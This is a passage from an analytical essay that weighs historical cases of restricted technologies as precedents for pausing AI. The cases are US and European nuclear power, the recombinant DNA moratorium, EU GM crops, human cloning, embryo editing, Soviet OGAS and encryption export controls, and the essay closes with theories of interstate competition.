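| Prince Edward Island: cars | 1908–1913, partly to about 1919 | More people wanted cars | 5 to 11 years |
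| Bermuda: private cars | 1908–1946 | Wartime traffic and a worn-out railway | Up to 38 years |

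## Nuclear power as the closest modern case

Nuclear power is the strongest modern candidate for a general-purpose technology that societies slowed for decades, although economists disagree about whether it is general-purpose. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter" (quoted in an American Academy of Arts and Sciences essay). *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (Jeffrey Heninger, 2023) cites the Commission's 1973 projection that reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

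The forecasts of capacity were even further off. In 2000 the United States had 98 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, and one gigawatt is roughly one large reactor. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission had expected between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts by then, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the US Energy Information Administration.

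### From safety rules to cancelled orders

The Commission, and from 1975 its successor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used documents called regulatory guides to tell utilities what counted as safe design. Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a count by the analyst Charles Komanoff of 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court ruling forced another revision of the rules, which affected 88 reactors. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to further revisions.

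Pielke writes that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely needed 150 to 200 months. Delay raises the cost even if nobody has to rebuild anything, because the utility pays interest on its loans while it has no electricity to sell. If it spends evenly over *T* years and borrows at an interest rate *r*, interest multiplies the construction cost by (e^(*rT*) − 1)/(*rT*). At a rate of 5 per cent, interest adds 14 per cent to the cost over five years and 37 per cent over twelve. At 10 per cent, it adds 93 per cent over twelve years.

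Construction costs rose even without interest. Gielecki and Hewlett give averages for 75 plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt:

| Construction began | First estimate | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 |

Utilities kept raising their cost estimates, but never by enough. Running the plants also became more expensive. The average plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990. At a typical single-reactor plant, the number of people overseeing the work rose from one for every 23 production workers to nearly one for every production worker.

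Utilities stopped ordering reactors and cancelled many they had already ordered. In the United States, they cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978 and placed no further orders for about thirty years. In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reported that one plant in Washington state had been postponed indefinitely when it was 60 per cent complete and had cost $2.1 billion. OTA described nuclear power as an option that no utility would seriously consider.

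Finishing a plant did not guarantee that it would run. The Shoreham plant near New York took 12 years and $4.2 billion to build, according to Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. In a comment on Pielke's article, the regulator's former project manager for Shoreham recalls that the county and the state governor refused to take part in evacuation planning, and that the reactor never exceeded 5 per cent of full power.

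The Federation of American Scientists' *Can Nuclear Energy Survive Public Scrutiny?* (1975) pointed out that earlier inventions had generally escaped the detailed examination that nuclear power faced, and attributed the change to a better-informed public and a growing number of campaign groups. If that is right, how easily steam and electricity spread may be a poor guide to what happens to technologies introduced after about 1960.

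### How much of the slowing was due to regulation

Pielke regards the rise in cost as a policy choice. His main evidence is a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering and colleagues, who found that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, excluding interest. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the plants unfinished in 1979 included those already late and over budget.

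He also cites *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), which traced 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings. Paperwork and redesign for the regulator account for only part of that 72 per cent. Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied why the cost of one component rose from 1976 to 2017. This was the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. Another 30 per cent or so came from research and redesign, which had several aims including safety, and the rest came from falling productivity with no direct link to regulation. In a survey of six sites, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per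 cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because poor management left them without tools or materials or put several crews in the same space.

The 30 per cent figure is the best available measure of regulation's direct effect, but it covers a building whose direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's total. Assigning each change to a cause also required much judgement. The figure leaves out indirect effects as well. Constant redesign may well have been one reason crews were badly organised and demoralised.

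None of these studies explains why orders collapsed five years before Three Mile Island. Slowing growth in demand is a better explanation. American electricity use grew by 8.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973 but by only 2.9 per cent a year over the next two decades. Utilities had ordered too many power stations, and they cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones. Some were also running out of money and facing harder terms from lenders, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

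A rough calculation shows how much slower demand might have mattered. GAO's *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a 1979 report by the auditors of the US Congress, credits reactors with more than half of the growth in electricity output since 1972. If reactors had started from 5 per cent of output in 1974 and continued to supply half of all growth, they would have reached about 44 per cent by 2000 with demand rising at the old rate, and about 29 per cent at the new rate. Slower demand would then account for 15 of the 24 percentage points between 44 per cent and the actual 20. This probably overstates the effect of slower demand, since cheap enough reactors could also have replaced existing coal plants.

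Regulation was therefore probably not the main reason that orders collapsed in the mid-1970s. It more plausibly explains why they did not resume for so long, although cheap natural gas was a serious competitor by the 1990s.

### France, Germany, Italy and China

Other countries with the same technology made different choices. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government committed to nuclear power without a public or parliamentary debate. It built 34 reactors of one basic design, typically in 65 to 90 months each, and France now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. France had little coal, oil or gas of its own, so American policy alone does not explain the whole gap between France's 70 per cent and America's 20. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that construction costs also rose in France, at least doubling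 between the 1960s and the 2000s, while American costs rose about tenfold. In a later correction, Liu and colleagues add that French auditors put the cost of recent construction at more than $10 a watt.

Germany gave up nuclear power, closing its last plants in April 2023. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Heninger for AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, traces the movement against nuclear power to local protests at Wyhl in the 1970s. German firms started no new reactors after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided on a gradual exit. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then returned to the exit after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. An economic study cited by AI Impacts estimates that closing the first half of the plants added $1.6 billion in operating expenses, $1.8 billion in climate damage and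 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year, against a benefit of $0.2 billion from less waste and a lower risk of accidents.

Italy and Austria, which use less electricity, have gone longer without operating nuclear plants. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected them in 2011. Austria completed a reactor at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly decided in 1978 not to switch it on, and it never ran. But Austria gets most of its electricity from dams, and all three countries can import power from neighbours with reactors.

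China, by contrast, is expanding nuclear power. It had 58 reactors in 2024, has approved about ten more a year since 2022, and usually finishes one in five to six years. Liu and colleagues found that its construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have changed little since. They credit domestically made components, some of which cost half as much as imports, along with stable rules and cheap loans to state-owned companies. South Korea also cut its costs, by repeating a standard design. Rising costs are therefore not inherent to the technology, although Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that independently checked figures for both countries are largely missing. Even China, which wants nuclear power and can build it cheaply, gets only about 5 per cent of its electricity from reactors. This suggests that restrictions elsewhere only partly explain why nuclear power never became dominant.

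### Heninger's argument from muddling along

Heninger argues from the history of US nuclear power that a scary technology can stall for about 50 years under normal institutions, and he considers such an outcome dull rather than dystopian. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that no new nuclear plant would be built in the United States until 2023. They might have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, an ordinary regulator kept tightening its rules until new plants became unprofitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger draws the comparison in response to people who argue that stopping AI for decades would require a global police state or end in disaster.

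The period somewhat favors his case, as he admits in a footnote. It runs from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, and a reactor begun in 1973 opened in Tennessee in 2016. A stricter measure is the gap between construction starts on reactors that eventually ran. That gap lasted 35 years, from 1978 to 2013, well over the twenty years needed to pass a twenty-year test of durable slowing.

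He also believes that American rules held back reactor research worldwide, since even China's newest experimental designs descend from American and German reactors of the 1960s. The dates fit at least as well with another explanation, that the industry had settled on its designs before most of the regulation. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, writes that experiments with different reactor types were over by the mid-1960s, when two designs had become standard.

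It is less clear whether anyone intended the result than how long it lasted. AI Impacts leaves open whether campaigners deliberately used safety rules to stop nuclear power or whether the regulator had no incentive to see plants built. Officials get blamed for approving a reactor that fails, but not for a reactor that was never built. The American case shows that a society can lose decades of a technology's growth through many smaller decisions. Germany, Italy and Austria are better evidence than the American case that a society can deliberately choose to give up that growth.

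### What the United States gave up

AI Impacts estimates that the high cost of building reactors directly costs the United States $16 billion a year. It assumes that new reactors could have replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours, saving $20 per megawatt-hour. That saving depends on building reactors as cheaply as South Korea does, and it nearly disappears if they replace gas instead. Cleaner air would also have prevented roughly 2,000 deaths a year if the reactors had replaced gas, or 20,000 if they had replaced coal. Lower emissions would have been worth another $20 billion to $30 billion.

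These are large sums, but $16 billion is only about 0.06 per cent of American national income. The larger benefits, better health and a cooler climate, would have gone to the public rather than to the utilities that had to pay for the plants. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show strong resistance to temptation. So nuclear power is good evidence that countries will forgo something valuable to society as a whole. It is much weaker evidence that they will forgo a technology whose owner can collect most of the gains, and it hardly tests the claim by Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize about quick and overwhelming advantages.

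### Did nuclear power have close substitutes in 1955?

China's small nuclear share supports the view of Barnett and colleagues that nuclear power was easy to restrict because it had substitutes. But defenders of the no-precedent claim who also cite those substitutes to argue that nuclear power was not a general-purpose technology are relying on hindsight. A fair test is whether they could have made that argument in 1955.

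Other fuels could replace nuclear power in generating electricity. Tybout (1957), in a paper for Congress, compared fuels by their energy content, provisionally assuming that they were good substitutes for one another. Around 1960 the first commercial reactors were running over budget "amid a flood of cheap coal", according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. But planners expected fossil fuel shortages, and many saw nuclear power as the only long-term way to avoid them. As late as 1974, *Comparative Evaluation of Solar, Fission, Fusion, and Fossil Energy Resources*, a report for NASA (Clement, 1974), included an estimate that reactors would match or overtake fossil fuels in American power generation by 2000.

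People in 1955 also expected nuclear technology to do much more than generate electricity. The first nuclear submarine went to sea that January, and engineers were working on nuclear aircraft and merchant ships. At a United Nations conference in Geneva that August, scientists discussed radioactive isotopes for medicine, farming and industry. Coal could not do most of these things. An economist using today's definitions would probably have called nuclear technology an emerging general-purpose technology. Anyone who believed the no-precedent claim would have predicted that no rich country would give it up.

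A better argument for excluding nuclear power, which holds whether or not it had substitutes, is that the countries that abandoned it gave up only one branch of a broad technology. Nobody has given up nuclear technology as a whole. Germany and Italy stopped generating nuclear electricity, but their hospitals still use isotopes. Nuclear electricity is the same as any other electricity, so it enables few inventions that coal power would not. The timing suggests that regulation is not why the other branches stayed small. The United States cancelled its nuclear aircraft in 1961 and withdrew its nuclear cargo ship, the *Savannah*, about ten years later because the ship cost too much to run. Both were failing before the main wave of safety rules.

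Nuclear power is therefore a doubtful example of a general-purpose technology and should count for less as evidence than a clear example would, provided that advanced AI has to pass the same test.

### Slowed, forgone, or coming back

The other reply is that countries slowed nuclear power without forgoing it. That is true of the world as a whole and of the United States, which still generates more nuclear electricity than any other country, but Germany, Italy and Austria did forgo it. The reply also supports only the strict version of the no-precedent claim, because a technology held at a third of its expected share for a generation is a precedent for delay, whatever happens afterwards.

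Policy has since shifted back in favour of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered faster reactor licensing and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium repealed its plan to close its reactors the same month, although Taiwan shut its last one. More than 30 countries have pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity. Much of the new interest comes from AI. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison, 2026) describes some of the largest technology companies suddenly embracing reactors to supply their data centres. Microsoft has agreed to buy all the output of a reactor that Constellation Energy plans to reopen at Three Mile Island, C3 News Magazine reports, and Amazon is investing in small reactors.

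This revival supports the view that restraint was easy because demand was weak. Once large customers wanted more electricity, the government began to loosen the rules. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that the government is undermining nuclear safety to serve AI. Opposition could return. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities will not accept plants that bring them the risks but few direct economic benefits. The country also still has no permanent storage site for its most radioactive waste.

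Reversing the policy does not quickly undo its effects. The two reactors completed at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, and the US Department of Energy blamed part of the overrun on a workforce that had lost its experience during the 30-year gap. The second reactor was cheaper than the first, so the skills can be relearned. But new reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*. American nuclear capacity will probably stay close to its 1990 level well into the 2030s, even if the new policy lasts.

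## Computing and biotechnology: restricting a branch while keeping the technology

Germany and Italy closed their reactors but kept using isotopes in hospitals. Governments and scientists have made similar choices in biotechnology, halting particular experiments, crops and reproductive techniques while the rest of the field grew. There are fewer examples in computing, and in most of them a government was trying to keep computers or software from others.

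### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Their usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so some biochemists worried that an engineered strain might escape and spread disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA able to copy itself inside a cell. The eleven signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

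Other recombinant work could continue. Some researchers resented safety precautions even before the letter appeared. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at a 1973 meeting that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. Yet according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium.

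The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers matched to the risk. Some barriers were physical, from laboratory coats to airlocks and showers, and others were biological, such as weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lists the few experiments that stayed off limits, which involved DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, or cultures of more than ten litres that might make something harmful.

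The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines temporarily barred researchers from deliberately releasing engineered organisms into the environment. At first they bound only scientists with NIH funding. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies then adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Congress considered a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have put such rules into law, but passed none.

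The voluntary agreement might not have held much longer. Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the Asilomar agreements were already losing their hold on scientists by spring 1976. He also thinks the guidelines needed revision within six months because the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain was to cause an epidemic.

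A looser version of the rules took effect in January 1979. In 1980 the NIH relaxed the containment rules for many experiments with the standard strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted that strain altogether. A proposal to turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code failed in 1982. That October, American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

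Scientists did forgo work in two narrow areas for a few months. The work resumed because those who had stopped it came to believe it was safe, without anyone having to defy the pause. Even if recombinant DNA itself is the general-purpose technology, as under the narrower definition of biotechnology, the pause was far too short to count as durable slowing.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

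Europe stopped approving new genetically modified crops without a law requiring it to. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would hold up further approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were ready. ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* notes that the European Community had approved no such products since 1998. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, call the halt a political decision by the member states.

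The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, where the European Community denied that any moratorium existed. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a panel found in 2006 that a moratorium had run from June 1999 to at least August 2003, when the panel was set up, and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a genetically modified sweetcorn for import as food. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* reports that American industry groups estimated their lost exports at about $300 million a year.

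European farmers have faced a much longer restriction. MON810, a maize that produces its own insecticide, was approved in 1998 and is still the only genetically modified crop they may grow. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, estimates that Spain planted almost 70,000 hectares of it in 2025, about 95 per cent of the European Union's total. Worldwide, modified crops cover around 200 million hectares. A modified potato for industrial starch was approved in 2010, but its maker stopped selling it in Europe two years later. Since 2015 member states have been free to ban the growing of even approved crops, and all but nine have done so in at least part of their territory.

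The restriction counts as durable slowing of a branch because it has lasted 28 years while other rich farming countries planted the crops freely. Compliance has been good, partly because a maize field is hard to hide and farmers buy their seed from a few large companies.

Europe gave up less than those figures suggest. Its livestock eat large amounts of imported genetically modified soya and maize. In December 2025 the European Commission authorised or renewed imports of four modified crops, but not their cultivation, after member states failed to agree either way (*Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops*, 2025). MON810 is also useful only where the corn borer, a moth larva, is a serious pest. But weak demand is partly a result of the restriction, because companies have little reason to develop crops they do not expect to be allowed to sell.

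The EU is now changing its law on gene-edited plants, in which breeders alter existing genes or add genes only from plants that could interbreed with the original. A regulation that came into force in July 2026 will apply from July 2028, the European Commission says. Its *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains that officials will treat an edited plant like any other if its changes could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label. Member states may also ban farmers from growing them, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026). Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law.

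The Commission says the new rules are meant to help farmers cope with drought and pests. But they also lift restrictions on the plants that inspectors would find hardest to police, since laboratories often cannot tell a simple edit from a natural mutation.

### Human reproductive cloning

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, proved that scientists could clone an adult mammal. Dozens of countries soon banned the use of cloning to make a baby. Several of them, including Britain, still let researchers clone embryos to obtain stem cells. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States has no federal ban, although several states have banned it.

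Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. A religious sect announced one in 2002 but never offered proof. Companies sell cloned dogs, cats, horses and cattle, so the restriction covers one application of a technique that is otherwise in commercial use.

Barnett and colleagues object that one generation is too short a test, and they are right about competition between states. If a government had started cloning its best scientists in 1997, the first clones would now be in their late twenties. No country has yet fallen behind by abstaining, so none has had to choose between its ban and its position in the world. The test may be even shorter than Barnett and colleagues suppose, because researchers first cloned monkeys by Dolly's method only around 2018, and earlier attempts on humans would probably have failed.

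But private customers, such as bereaved parents or billionaires who want a copy of themselves, would have to wait only nine months for a clone. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) shows how fast a reproductive technique can spread when people want it. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, despite strong religious and medical objections, and 40 years later there were more than eight million. Cloning could therefore have spread within a generation if demand had been strong and the method safe. Neither condition held, because most people who want a child have other ways to have one, and cloned animals often die before or soon after birth.

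Cloning is therefore weak evidence that societies can resist something they badly want. It is better evidence that a ban can last about thirty years without a known breach, which is as long as many proposed pauses on AI would need to last.

### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo, egg or sperm produces changes that a child can pass on to its own children. Chinese researchers first reported editing human embryos in 2015, using the cheap and precise tool CRISPR, and prominent scientists called for a halt to any attempt to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. *Trust in Science* compares these events with those of 1974, when private discussions also led to a published appeal and then a conference. This time many countries also had laws. A 2020 survey led by the philosopher Françoise Baylis found that, of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited such a pregnancy, five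 of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child followed in 2019. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China made such work a specific crime in 2021. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he did not go ahead. Nobody confirmed another birth from edited embryos in the six years after the third child was born.

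The authorities learned of the twins because He Jiankui wanted credit for them. A doctor who kept quiet might have escaped notice, so there may have been more births than the known ones. Still, governments responded to the breach by tightening the restriction. People who think technology is unstoppable might have expected a rush of imitators instead.

Gene editing that patients cannot pass on to their children has moved ahead. In 2023 Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment, which alters a patient's own blood cells to treat sickle-cell disease. Couples who carry an inherited disease can usually test several IVF embryos and choose a healthy one, so few of them need heritable editing. That could change if editing came to offer traits that testing cannot. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could be made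 safe.

### OGAS, the Soviet network that nobody would fund

The nearest thing to a refusal in computing is the Soviet treatment of OGAS, a planned national computer network to help run the economy. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, spent the 1960s planning it. Thousands of computers in factories and offices would send data to some 200 regional centres and one in Moscow, so that planners could follow production as it happened instead of waiting for paper reports. Glushkov estimated that it would cost at least 20 billion roubles over 15 years.

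The Politburo considered the plan on 1 October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for a much smaller one, and his view prevailed. Historians mostly blame rivalry. Garbuzov's ministry and the Central Statistical Administration each feared that the other would control the network, and other ministries did not want outsiders to see their figures. The plan's enormous price was another objection.

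Nobody at the meeting proposed to do without computers, or even without networks. Ministries went on to build hundreds of separate systems that often could not exchange data. Soviet users gained a lasting link to the international network only in 1990, two decades after the first American one. But OGAS might not have closed that gap, because it would have depended on poor telephone lines and unreliable machines, and it was meant for central planning rather than open communication. The case shows that internal politics can hold up a promising project for a long time without anyone deciding that the technology is dangerous, but it is not an example of forgoing a technology.

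### Computers and encryption as forbidden exports

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. They raised the performance limit as technology improved and granted many exceptions. The Soviet side bought, smuggled and copied what it could. In the late 1960s its leaders chose to base a family of computers on IBM's System/360. In 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer on their way to Moscow.

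By the 1980s Western analysts commonly put Soviet computing about a decade behind the West. Export controls were one cause, along with poor manufacturing and a planning system that rewarded output over quality. CoCom's 45 years show how long allies can deny a technology to a rival. But its members kept every computer they wanted, so its history doesn't show whether they could have given up the technology themselves.

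The American limits on encryption had the same aim. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and until 1996 the law treated strong versions as munitions. Americans could use them freely at home, but the software that companies exported usually had keys of only 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers. The 128-bit keys available to Americans had 2⁸⁸ times as many values, far too many to search this way.

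Programmers found ways around the export limits. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters also published its code as a printed book, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. In 1993 the government offered the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while officials kept a copy of the keys, but hardly anyone bought it. American firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed strong encryption. The government lifted most of the limits in January 2000.

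Barnett and colleagues describe this episode as prosecutions of developers and mandatory backdoors that collapsed within five years, but this overstates the government's effort. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him, and the Clipper chip was formally voluntary. Five years is about right for the chip, but the export limits dated back to the Cold War. Officials also wanted to keep strong encryption for Americans rather than give it up, and to be able to read everyone's messages when necessary.

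### Why some branches stayed closed

| Branch | Result | Easy to see? | Who could do it | Demand | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky recombinant DNA experiments | Paused in 1974; largely open by 1982 | Partly, through grants and publications | Few laboratories at first, then many | Strong | Few |
| Growing modified crops in the EU | Nearly closed since 1998 | Yes | A few seed companies | Modest | Ordinary seed and imported feed |
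| Human reproductive cloning | Closed | Not reliably | Few laboratories | Weak | IVF, donor eggs and sperm |
| Heritable genome editing | Closed, with three known births | Not reliably | Many skilled laboratories | Weak so far | Embryo testing |
| Computers for the Soviet bloc | Partly denied until 1994 | Large machines only | A few Western manufacturers | Strong | Copies and weaker machines |
| Strong encryption abroad | Open by 2000 | No | Anyone with a computer | Strong | None |

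Demand and the availability of substitutes match the results best. Few people needed the branches of biotechnology that stayed closed, because another method gave them most of what they wanted. Visibility matters less. It helped Europe keep modified maize out of its fields, but cloning and embryo editing stayed rare even though a clinic could hide either.

How a restriction fails depends more on how many people are able to break it than on whether anyone wants it to fail. In 1974 a letter in a journal could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments, and most of them depended on the same few funders. No such letter could have reached everyone able to copy PGP. But many laboratories could now edit an embryo, and the threat of prison or a ruined career has so far deterred nearly all of them.

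The table omits a cause that mattered for recombinant DNA, a change in how dangerous the work seemed. Demand was strong, but researchers relaxed the rules only as evidence of safety accumulated. If an engineered microbe had caused an outbreak in 1977, the restrictions might well have lasted for decades despite demand from drug companies.

Six cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since good substitutes reduce demand. None of the six shows people voluntarily giving up, for decades, a branch they strongly wanted and could not replace. But the six also include no attempt to do so while the danger still looked serious, which is the situation advocates of a pause on frontier AI expect.

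## Why local bans failed: competition between states

Russia began building railways in earnest after losing a war to states that already had them, and Graubünden's voters let cars in partly because hoteliers feared that motorists would go elsewhere. In both places the pressure to lift the restriction came from outside. Economic historians have a general theory of such cases, which runs in four steps:

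1. A ruler, guild or union blocks a technology that threatens its income or power.
2. Rivals beyond its reach adopt the technology.
3. The blocker loses trade, skilled people or wars.
4. It lifts the ban, or its rivals overtake it.

An example from India shows both the mechanism and its limits. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, recounts that Bombay's trade unions fought new equipment and working practices in the cotton mills in the 1920s and 1930s, and that the city lost much of its market to other areas. Yet he also cites research by Susan Wolcott showing that Indian workers kept larger spindles out of Bombay, Ahmedabad and Sholapur, so losing trade evidently did not make the unions give in.

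The theory therefore holds only if some rival can use the technology, the rival's advantage comes soon enough to hurt the state that restricted it, and the harm reaches the people who decide. Ming China and Tokugawa Japan restricted ocean trade for well over a century, even with European ships off their coasts, because for most of that time their rulers lost little by it.

### Jones and Mokyr on divided Europe

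The best-known version of the theory comes from the economic historian Eric Jones. In *The European Miracle* (1981), he argued that sustained growth began in Europe partly because of political fragmentation, the division of the continent into independent, competing states. According to Bentley's *The European Miracle, Growth Recurring*, the empires of China, India and the Islamic world could take the wealth of merchants and entrepreneurs, but early modern European states could not. A merchant who disliked one ruler could move to another's territory and pay taxes there. Karayalçin (2004) modelled this formally, with European states competing for taxpayers who can leave.

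The idea is much older than Jones. David Hume argued in 1742 that learning does best among neighbouring independent states, partly because they copy one another but mainly because a small territory limits what its ruler can do.

In a VoxEU column, Mokyr applies the argument to ideas. He describes how smugglers carried Galileo's banned books out of Italy to be published in Protestant cities, one in Strasbourg in 1635 and another in Leiden in 1638. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam printed "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors. Any state that suppressed original thinkers risked losing them to a neighbour.

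He adds that division would have discouraged invention if it had confined each inventor or author to a small home market, a condition that people who cite the theory often leave out. Matthew Boulton told James Watt in 1769 that it was not worth making the steam engine for three counties, but well worth making it for the whole world. Europe avoided this problem because its scholars shared Latin, a religious heritage and an improving postal service, so a book published in one state soon had readers in the others.

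Books suit the theory unusually well because one smuggled copy is enough to print a new edition. It is much harder to move a railway or a power station across a border in secret. Mokyr's examples also depend on disagreement between the authorities. Galileo could publish in Leiden because its magistrates did not share the Church's view that his astronomy was dangerous.

### Guilds and the next town

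Competition could work on a much smaller scale than the state. A craft guild was an association of a city's masters in one trade. Mokyr describes how guilds came to control their members' prices and procedures, and who could take part. As late as 1772 the printers' guild used the law to stop a member from building an improved press.

A guild's powers usually ended where its city's jurisdiction did. Ogilvie (2014) writes in *The Economics of Guilds* that guilds weakened as industry moved to the countryside, where no city could fully enforce its rules because other cities' traders wanted to operate there too. The Flemish textile district of Hondschoote had tens of thousands of producers and traders who belonged to no guild, and Leiden, the largest Dutch textile city, abolished its craft guilds.

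*Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2017) models how nearby cities weaken a guild's resistance to a new technique. In the model, skilled workers oppose the technique because it lowers their earnings, but they stop when the adopting firm earns enough to compensate them. The more easily the firm can take customers from other towns, the more it earns.

As an invented example, suppose a machine would save a workshop one shilling on each piece of cloth but cost the local weavers 1,500 shillings a year. In an isolated town, the workshop sells 1,000 pieces a year whatever it charges, so it gains only 1,000 shillings and cannot fully compensate the weavers. If other towns are close by, it can cut its price by 0.4 shillings and sell 3,000 pieces. It then keeps 0.6 shillings of the saving on each piece, or 1,800 in all, which is enough to compensate the weavers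 and leave a profit of 300.

When the three economists fitted their model to data on competition between cities, it gave roughly the right dates for industrialisation in England and China. This is encouraging, but the two countries differed in many other ways, and two countries are a small test. The model also relies on the losers being compensated, which Mokyr thinks rarely happens directly because it is hard to identify them and measure their losses. The rural industries that Ogilvie describes did not depend on compensation, because their owners worked where the guild had no power.

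### When a ruler can afford to refuse

Guilds risked losing customers to competitors, while kings risked losing their thrones. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers block a technology when they fear that change will make them lose power at home, and rulers of middling strength are the most likely to do so. Foreign threats make rulers less inclined to block, because they might lose power to an enemy if their country falls behind.

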